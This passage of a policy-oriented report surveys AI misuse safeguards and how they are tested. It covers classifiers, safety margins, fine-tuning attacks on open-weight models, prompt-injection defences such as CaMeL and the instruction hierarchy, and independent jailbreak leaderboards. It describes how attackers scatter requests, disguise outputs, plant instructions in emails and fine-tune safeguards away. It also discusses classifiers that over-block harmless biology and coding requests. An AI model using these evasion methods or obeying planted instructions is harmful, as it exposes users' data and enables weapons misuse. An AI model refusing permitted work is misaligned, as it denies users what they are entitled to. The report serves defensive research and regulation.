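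Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial resistance is valuable, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). They present this as an illustration, not an estimate. A real attacker could look elsewhere for the missing steps, and someone who gets past the classifiers at one step will probably get past them at the next.

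The researchers then built a version that was practical for Anthropic to deploy. They lengthened the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The system needed 23.7% more computing power. The 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier also comes from this version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the work, reports that the rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to 19 conversations. Harmless chemistry questions were affected more than other topics.

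In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

The challenge was easier than a real attack because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough. A real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out.

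### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request through a long, otherwise innocent prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. These attacks often made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of PhD-level science fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive bad advice, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that, since the two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, people could find others that reduce it less.

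Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. It worked better but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can have a very low threshold because a false positive leads only to a second check, which the user never notices. In the final system, a probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For that traffic, the system then decides using a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's.

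The researchers had people attack each version. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Added computing (earlier pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
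| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

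The final system clearly uses much less computing, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. At the rate attackers achieved against the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Even if the new system were no better, chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. Finding only one vulnerability also doesn't establish that the final system is more secure than the two intermediate versions. The researchers also changed the questions and bounties between some of the tests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

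Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% also calls for caution, because it compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 sample. In the later comparison, the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is a little under a third. Both rates are low, and a vendor with such a system could not easily argue that strong classifiers make its product unusable. But these rates are averages over all traffic, and chemists would see many more refusals than novelists.

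According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the bounty programme found no attack that made the version with the low-compute classifier answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A legal test that gave "skilled testers" a fixed number of hours would therefore have to specify how skilled they must be and what tools they may use.

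Even with these limits, a regulator can learn more from tests in which people can adjust their attacks than from tests on stored prompts. Luo and Han ran 19 existing attacks against 15 defences and found that no single defence was always best. Well-chosen combinations gave much better protection with little loss of usefulness, but none of the attacks was designed to beat those combinations. Adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as usual.

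### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to accept many more false positives than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its classifiers have a "safety margin", a range of requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. In the example with ten requests, this means lowering the threshold to 0.25, which catches the hidden attacker but also blocks the toxicologist and two other people. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that only just gets past the classifier is likely to unlock something inside the margin, such as routine security work, while the dangerous requests remain blocked.

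In a separate post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists what they should and shouldn't block:

- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- *High-risk dual uses*, such as developing exploits. Security professionals do this work too, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic has better ways to identify them.
- *Low-risk dual uses*, such as finding flaws that other available models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
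- *Benign uses*, such as debugging and installing security updates. Blocks here are mistakes, though the margin makes some of them likely.

Researchers at Amazon got Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Before restoring access, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a modified version.

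Anthropic made false positives less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. A programmer whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, but not from Fable 5. This makes a low threshold for flagging requests easier to tolerate, at least for users who don't need the best model.

At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company narrowed it by rewriting the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the system then switched to the weaker model about 85% less often on biology questions. People can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

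Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it did not publish how often the classifier misses them. The 85% figure could mean that the classifier has become better at telling harmless biology from dangerous biology, that the company has accepted more misses, or both. An outsider would need both error rates on the same set of requests to know which.

### When anyone can download the weights

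Classifiers work only if the person running the model leaves them on. A vendor can publish them with an open-weight model, and an honest deployer may want to use them, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. Probes have the same limitation.

Safety training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can undo the usual methods. Developers of methods designed to resist tampering often claim that they withstand thousands of steps, but when other teams test them, the best withstand only several hundred. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The email firm from the earlier example could likewise weaken its model's safeguards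 by training it on old customer messages.

Data filtering withstands more fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology text, over ten times more than models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Although this is a big improvement, it isn't a big obstacle to an attacker, because each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $100 if renting one costs $3 an hour.

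O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but suggest that attackers may lack good training data. The biology papers they used belong to a larger research collection that cost more than $200,000 to produce, but that sum also paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers themselves came from PubMed, a public database. Truly dangerous material may be harder to obtain, but nobody has measured how much harder.

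A vendor can go beyond filtering and train the model against unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, then after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring a model of about a billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The larger amount is still only about as much text as a few hundred research papers. Performance on other subjects fell only slightly, and the advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model.

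The figure for filtering alone seems to conflict with the result of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The two studies used different models and subjects, and they also measured success differently, which probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi counted a safeguard as broken once the model could predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model may pick up the style of such papers long before it learns the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi tested medical questions, their model scored lower than the one trained on filtered documents throughout the attack, but by the end it had no advantage over one trained with token-level filtering. A standard requiring an open-weight model to withstand a given amount of fine-tuning would mean little unless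 it also named the test.

Developers of open biological models also depend on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Researchers have since improved some of its risky capabilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

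None of these safeguards stops an attacker who has both the dangerous text and the means to train a model. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models and also put the relevant information in the prompt, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. Casper and colleagues conclude that protections built into the weights can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. A vendor can test how burdensome by trying harmful fine-tuning on its own model before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

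## Experiments on making models resist prompt injection

Most defences against jailbreaks target dangerous subject matter, which prompt injections often don't contain. An email assistant might routinely forward invoices for a customer, but forwarding one on instructions in a stranger's email would be theft. A vendor can't filter invoices out of the training data, and a classifier that detects weapons content isn't designed to flag one. The model has to identify who is giving an instruction, although all the text reaches it in a single stream.

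Anthropic's results suggest that jailbreaks and prompt injection are largely separate problems. The company releases its largest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, and Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards apparently made no difference in a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder reports that attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5.

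*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack that use planted text. An attack on the control flow changes the task, so that an assistant asked to summarise a mailbox sends out invoices instead. An attack on the data flow leaves the task unchanged but corrupts the data the assistant uses. For example, a customer asks for a supplier's bank details, and the assistant finds false ones that the attacker has emailed. Some defences stop the first kind almost completely but are much less effective against the second.

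### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed teaching models to rank instructions by source. It compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, where a program can do anything. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges. The proposed hierarchy puts the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second, and material from tools, such as web pages and emails, last. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source.

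The researchers generated examples of such conflicts and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For the email assistant, an example might combine the request "summarise today's mail" with an email containing a planted instruction to forward invoices, and the correct answer would be an ordinary summary.

To simplify matters, the researchers had the model ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results. This is safe but crude, because a customer who asks the assistant to check in for a flight probably does want it to follow the steps in the airline's email. It is harder for a model to follow the instructions that serve the customer's request and ignore the rest. A model that errs towards ignoring instructions will seem unhelpful rather than dangerous.

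The method also depends on the deployer's software, which attaches the labels that the model learns to trust. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes correct labelling as a security requirement because a privileged label gives any text inside it more influence. If the email firm's software pastes incoming mail into the field meant for the firm's own instructions, even a model that ranks sources perfectly will obey instructions in a stranger's email.

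Products now often have more than three sources of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy from three levels to five, which raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten. It also trains the model to treat some violations as worse than others. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts as more serious than a conflict near the bottom of the ranking.

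### Preference training

That method relies on preference training, in which the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour one. Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced SecAlign, the best-known use of this technique against prompt injection, in 2024. They take an ordinary request with accompanying data and insert an instruction into the data. They then pair a good answer, which carries out the request, with a bad answer, which obeys the inserted instruction.

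The training lowers a quantity called the loss. In the common method, direct preference optimisation, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad)) ] ).

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives the same answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the summary twice as likely and forwarding invoices a hundred times less likely. The bracket is then log 2 + log 100, or about 5.3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.46.

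Including the bad answer helps because the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. But if the probability of a bad answer starts at 20%, a hundredfold reduction still leaves it at 0.2%, and that figure applies to only one prompt. An attacker can choose a different wording, for which the probability may have fallen much less. SecAlign reported success rates below 10% for several types of attack, including some more sophisticated than those in its training data. That was a large improvement for the time, though an email service that disclosed invoices in even 1% of attacks would be hard to sell.

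### Google's adversarial training of Gemini

Google DeepMind (2025) gives the most informative account of this kind of training on a commercial model and calls its method "model hardening". An automated attacker writes injections meant to extract sensitive information in realistic scenarios and keeps the ones that work. The researchers pair each successful injection with an answer that follows the user's request and ignores the planted instruction, then fine-tune Gemini on these examples.

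*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the results. One of its scenarios closely resembles the email firm's product. The model can read a mailbox and call tools, the attacker controls the text of an incoming message, and the attack succeeds if the model sends private information to the attacker. With the training, the success rate of attacks fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario, but only from 100% to 94.6% in a calendar scenario.

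The difference between the two scenarios matters more for a legal standard than either number. A vendor that published only the email result could truthfully say it had nearly halved the attack success rate, while a deployer building a calendar assistant would get almost no protection. Training seems to teach a model more about the situations it has practised than about others. Either result would satisfy a requirement to "train against prompt injection".

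The training caused no noticeable loss of usefulness, so it is hard for a vendor to argue against having to do it. The training also works well with other defences. When the researchers combined the trained model with an external defence, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time.

Google's researchers also found that several simple defences, such as marking the untrusted text or asking the model to check its own behaviour, did well against a fixed collection of attacks. These defences did much worse once the automated attacker could adjust its text to each one. Evidence from real products is harder to find. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks on them.

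### What vendors report about their newer models

The success rates that vendors report for injection attacks have fallen a long way since then. The table gives some of their figures for 2026, with Gemini 2.5 for comparison. The vendors used different attackers and tasks, so a lower figure doesn't mean that one company's model is safer than another's.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
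| Gemini 2.5 (May 2025) | Email scenario | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 (May 2025) | Calendar scenario | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Planted text, average of several tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (August 2026) | Planted text, average of several tests | 3.32% |
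| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | Planted text, average of several tests | 2.94% |

The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took the two coding figures from Anthropic's system card, a document in which a vendor describes a model's tests and risks. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that the figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the odds of a real breach. Real attackers might be less skilled than OpenAI's automated attacker, or they might try many more times.

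OpenAI also measured direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of those, roughly one seventy-fifth of its rate for planted text. The tests differ, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that a model can become very good at ranking the developer above the user and remain noticeably worse at ignoring instructions planted in a web page. One likely reason is that an agent must use the content of web pages to do its job.

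The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but it covers only browsing in Anthropic's own software. If the true attack success rate were 2% and the scenarios were independent, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successful attacks about 7% of the time. In Gray Swan's more general test, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was still 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the product around it. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by type of use. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without them and 57.1% with them. The coding figure alone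 would have badly misled a deployer building a product that clicks through websites. The vendor can measure these differences before release far more easily than each customer can, which is a good argument for requiring it to publish attack success rates by type of use.

Later documents claim further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". Such rankings help a buyer choose between two models, but deciding whether either is safe enough to connect to a mailbox requires knowing how often attacks succeed. Models can also be replaced before a deployer finishes building a product on them. Anthropic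 replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on November 9, so a deployer who relied on the Fable 5.1 figures would already be applying them to a different model. The Gemini 2.5 results are even older and are a poor guide to Gemini 4.

### Keeping the planner away from the mail

Another approach assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model and designs the application to limit the harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where every piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each use of a tool.

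Suppose the email firm's customer writes, "Tell my accountant how much the printing company says we owe." Before anyone has opened an email, the privileged model produces a plan like this:

1. Find the latest email from the printing company.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the amount due.
3. Look up the accountant's address in the customer's contacts.
4. Send the amount to that address.

If the printing company's email contains a planted instruction to forward all invoices, only the quarantined model reads it. The instruction may well change that model's answer, but the model can't send anything, and its answer only fills the space for "amount due". The plan keeps its original four steps, none of which forwards invoices.

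The rules deal with subtler cases. For example, the customer might have asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gives, and an attacker might have put in his own. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, so a rule can block the message or require the customer's approval. The firm might allow messages only to addresses that the customer typed or saved.

AgentDojo, the benchmark that CaMeL's creators used, simulates office work, banking, travel booking and a messaging service. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, which pair tasks with possible attacker goals. Testers record how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker succeeds. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable performance on the tasks. According to CaMeL's creators, it completed 77% of the tasks with its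 security guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% that an undefended system completed.

For some products the loss would be greater than that, because many people want an assistant precisely for open-ended errands. If the customer writes, "Do what Anna asks in her last email", the plan depends on text that the privileged model isn't allowed to see. The system can refuse, ask the customer to spell out the task, or let the email influence the plan and give up the guarantee.

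CaMeL is also less effective against false information. If an attacker's email states that the customer owes £9,000 instead of £900, the quarantined model will extract £9,000 and the accountant will receive that figure. This breaks no rule, since the amount was supposed to come from an email. A careful human secretary could make the same mistake, and it would be strange to blame the model's vendor for it.

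A business can adopt this design without the vendor's help because it needs no access to the model's internals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for companies that can't retrain a model. The paper compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which limits the systems an application can reach. A sandbox that lets the assistant send mail also lets a hijacked assistant send stolen data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL checks each message, including where its contents came from.

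The guarantee depends on the software that enforces it. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it hard to check in advance how information will move through a plan. Someone also has to write the rules, and a small firm may make them too loose, or so strict that the assistant asks for approval twenty times a day and the customer stops reading the requests.

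### Cheaper layers around the model

Most products use simpler measures. Google uses several to protect Gemini, in addition to the training. Classifiers screen incoming content for injections, and Google adds reminders to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Software removes suspicious links from the output, because a link can carry private data to whoever runs the website it points to. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain actions and notifies users when it has blocked something.

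Here Google is acting mostly as a deployer. It makes both the model and the email and calendar applications that the model works in, so it can adjust all the layers together. The same is true of Anthropic with its browser software, where Opus 5 scored zero. A firm that rents only the model benefits from the training but may get none of the other layers, so a vendor's result for its own product can overstate the protection such customers receive.

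David C, in the post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He prefers marking outside text as data. Microsoft found that this makes injection harder, and even simple tags can help. He also recommends detailed logs. Attackers usually need several tries to make an injection work, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. The email firm is in a good position to notice such failures because it knows what its assistant normally does.

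His test for permissions is more demanding, because it requires a developer to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If an assistant can search a whole mailbox and write to anyone, the developer should assume an attacker could read the customer's mail and send messages in the customer's name. If the firm wouldn't accept that outcome even rarely, it has to remove one of the tools or require a check before the assistant uses it.

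### Which failures belong to whom

The email assistant can fail in several ways, and the remedy is in different hands each time.

| What goes wrong | Who can prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a planted order in a correctly labelled email | Vendor | Training and adaptive testing, which make this rarer |
| The application labels the email as the firm's own instructions | Deployer | Correct labelling |
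| A hijacked assistant sends invoices to a stranger | Deployer | Rules on recipients, or the customer's approval |
| A link in the assistant's answer carries data away | Deployer | Removing or blocking links |
| The customer approves a message without reading it | Deployer in part, otherwise the customer | Fewer and clearer requests for approval |
| An email gives a false amount | Neither, reliably | Checking against another record |

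Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two kinds of defence combine. Suppose attackers send one planted email to each of the firm's 10,000 customers, and the model obeys 3% of them. That makes 300 attempts to send invoices out. If the vendor's next model halves the rate, there are 150 attempts. If the firm instead keeps the old model but requires customers to approve anything sent to a new address, and they wrongly approve one request in twenty, 15 messages get out. With both measures, seven or eight get out. Blocking all messages to new addresses would reduce the number to zero, even with the old model, but customers could then never use the assistant to write to someone new.

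In this example the deployer's measure does more than the vendor's, and it would be odd to hold the vendor responsible for all 300 leaks when a single click could have stopped most of them. But the vendor's improvement reaches every deployer, including those who will never add a click. Only the vendor can make a model better at distinguishing the customer's instructions from a stranger's when both are in plain English. A deployer can't make up for a model's weakness at this by limiting its permissions if the product has to act on what it reads.

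A vendor can also make the deployer's work easier. The email firm can label text by source only if the vendor's interface offers separate places for instructions and outside content, and it can plan for the remaining risk only if the vendor publishes realistic attack success rates. Both are modest requirements, since neither depends on a breakthrough and a vendor can show that it has met them.

### Whether anyone expects a full solution

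David C doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection because he sees a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary program with this flaw, but he argues that they can't fix a language model the same way. He therefore says developers should reduce the chance and the impact of an attack, and avoid using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

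The vendors have said much the same. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google does not expect training alone to solve the problem. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" but hoped that agents could one day do valuable work without significant risk.

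Vendors benefit from the view that injection is unavoidable, because customers who accept it will expect less compensation after an attack. The National Cyber Security Centre has no model to sell and reached the same conclusion, which makes the conclusion more credible. All these statements came before Opus 5's result in the browser. That result is a reason to expect more from vendors than in 2025, but the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios can't prove that no wording will work, and the proofs discussed earlier give little hope that training could ever guarantee it.

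Designs like CaMeL can give firm guarantees against particular actions, but they limit what an agent can do. The Record, reporting on David C's post, noted that the person who proposed one simple fix conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The fix appears to be the rule, mentioned earlier, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that followed this rule strictly could take almost no action in response to a stranger's email.

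David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and a decade of leaks passed before better defaults made them rare. To prevent them, makers of database software had to supply a way to keep data apart from commands, and website programmers had to use it. Model vendors can so far supply only a weaker version of that separation, so the firms that build on their models are left with a larger share of the work than website programmers ever had.

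## Independent tests of released models

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from vendors or from testers they hired. A vendor chooses which attacks to run and which results to publish, and even an honest test can miss attacks that an outsider finds. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes one such case, involving a mode of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, that replaces the user's approvals with automatic checks. Anthropic hired a firm to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

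Both results can be right, because Rehberger needed only one attack that worked. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, a score of zero would still be compatible with about 4% of attacks working.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same jailbreaks against the leading models of four vendors. Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical and state their harmful purpose openly.

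The researchers combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester picked the other 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 different requests, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72, or 75%.

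| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random attacks, even though the tester had not tailored any to a particular model.

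The average cost is what the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found none for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated a lower bound for those models instead. If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a pool all fail, the share of the pool that would work is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence (−ln 0.05 / 1,000). An attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try more than 300 attacks to find one that works, and multiplying that number by the price of testing one attack gives the lower bound. The true cost could be much higher, or the pool might contain no universal jailbreak.

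These prices depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 at $24. The full report also has a second estimate, $206, for an attacker who stops at the first success but pays to confirm that it is reliable. That estimate adjusts for attacks that are minor variations on one another. The ranking of the four models is the same either way, but a law that set a minimum price for a jailbreak would have to specify the calculation. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

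The cost estimates show no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain looks too strong. But the biology result is uncertain, because people checked a sample of the automatic grader's scores and found that it had missed a third of the successful biology answers. If it missed a third of the answers to every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67% and fail the test. The misses can't have been that evenly spread, since ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass in biology, but the researchers may well have undercounted universal jailbreaks.

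The test also favours models that refuse too much, because all 360 requests are harmful. Fable 5 was tested in mid-July, when its safety margin still covered nearly all of biology. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, but Timm and colleagues argue that wrong answers are unlikely to explain such large differences between models, which seems reasonable.

A second tester produced a similar ranking. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) put Fable 5 at the top of its August security leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

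### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published these results together with its proposed Minimal Standard, which combines a duty of effort with a duty of result. The reasoning is that several vendors already use defences against these attacks in commercial products and have described them publicly. A vendor whose model is vulnerable to the same attacks can't easily argue that nobody knows how to stop them. The recommended measures include independent filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning and internal signals, and tests that combine attacks.

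This is a better basis for a legal duty than a success rate chosen by guesswork, because competitors have shown that it is achievable. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services, and a court deciding what care is reasonable might also find it useful. However, a standard based on rivals' performance rises only if those rivals improve. If the leading vendors all relaxed their safeguards to save money, the same reasoning would support a lower standard.

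Vendors with weaker defences would also need time to catch up. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Even if the methods are public, a new company couldn't expect the same result after a week's work.

The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Version 1.0 of the standard includes only static attacks, which are fixed in advance. It leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers to find a weakness, because these cost too much to run on such a scale. It also sets no limit on false positives.

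The comparison covered only hosted models, and most of the recommended defences work only if the vendor runs the model, so the standard is a poor fit for open-weight models.

### Hours of expert work

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its specialists take to break a model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. This is real progress, although the comparison covers only two models and certain kinds of request. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

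Vendors also differ widely. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's attack team, the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others took about five hours. Jailbreaks for some kinds of request took only about ten minutes, because companies had focused on preventing a subset of misuse. People online can therefore quickly get a model to write abuse even if it resists questions about weapons for hours.

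These times would be easy to turn into a legal test, such as requiring a model to withstand the institute's team for two hours. That test would have separated the stronger vendors from the weaker ones, but its results would depend on that particular team. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in the spring of 2026. A beginner might never manage it alone, but could copy a published method in minutes. The institute also shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problems, so each time applies to a model that may soon change.

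### Tests of open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted instructions.

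DeepSeek's later V4-Pro did no better in a different test. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak for the previous model also worked, unchanged, on V4-Pro. FAR.AI used a jailbroken V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for its July comparison.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by an industry consortium in October, found smaller effects across eight open-weight models. They took 264 harmful prompts covering 11 hazards, from violent crime to defamation, and tested each one both plainly and inside known jailbreaks. Their main measure is the "resilience gap":

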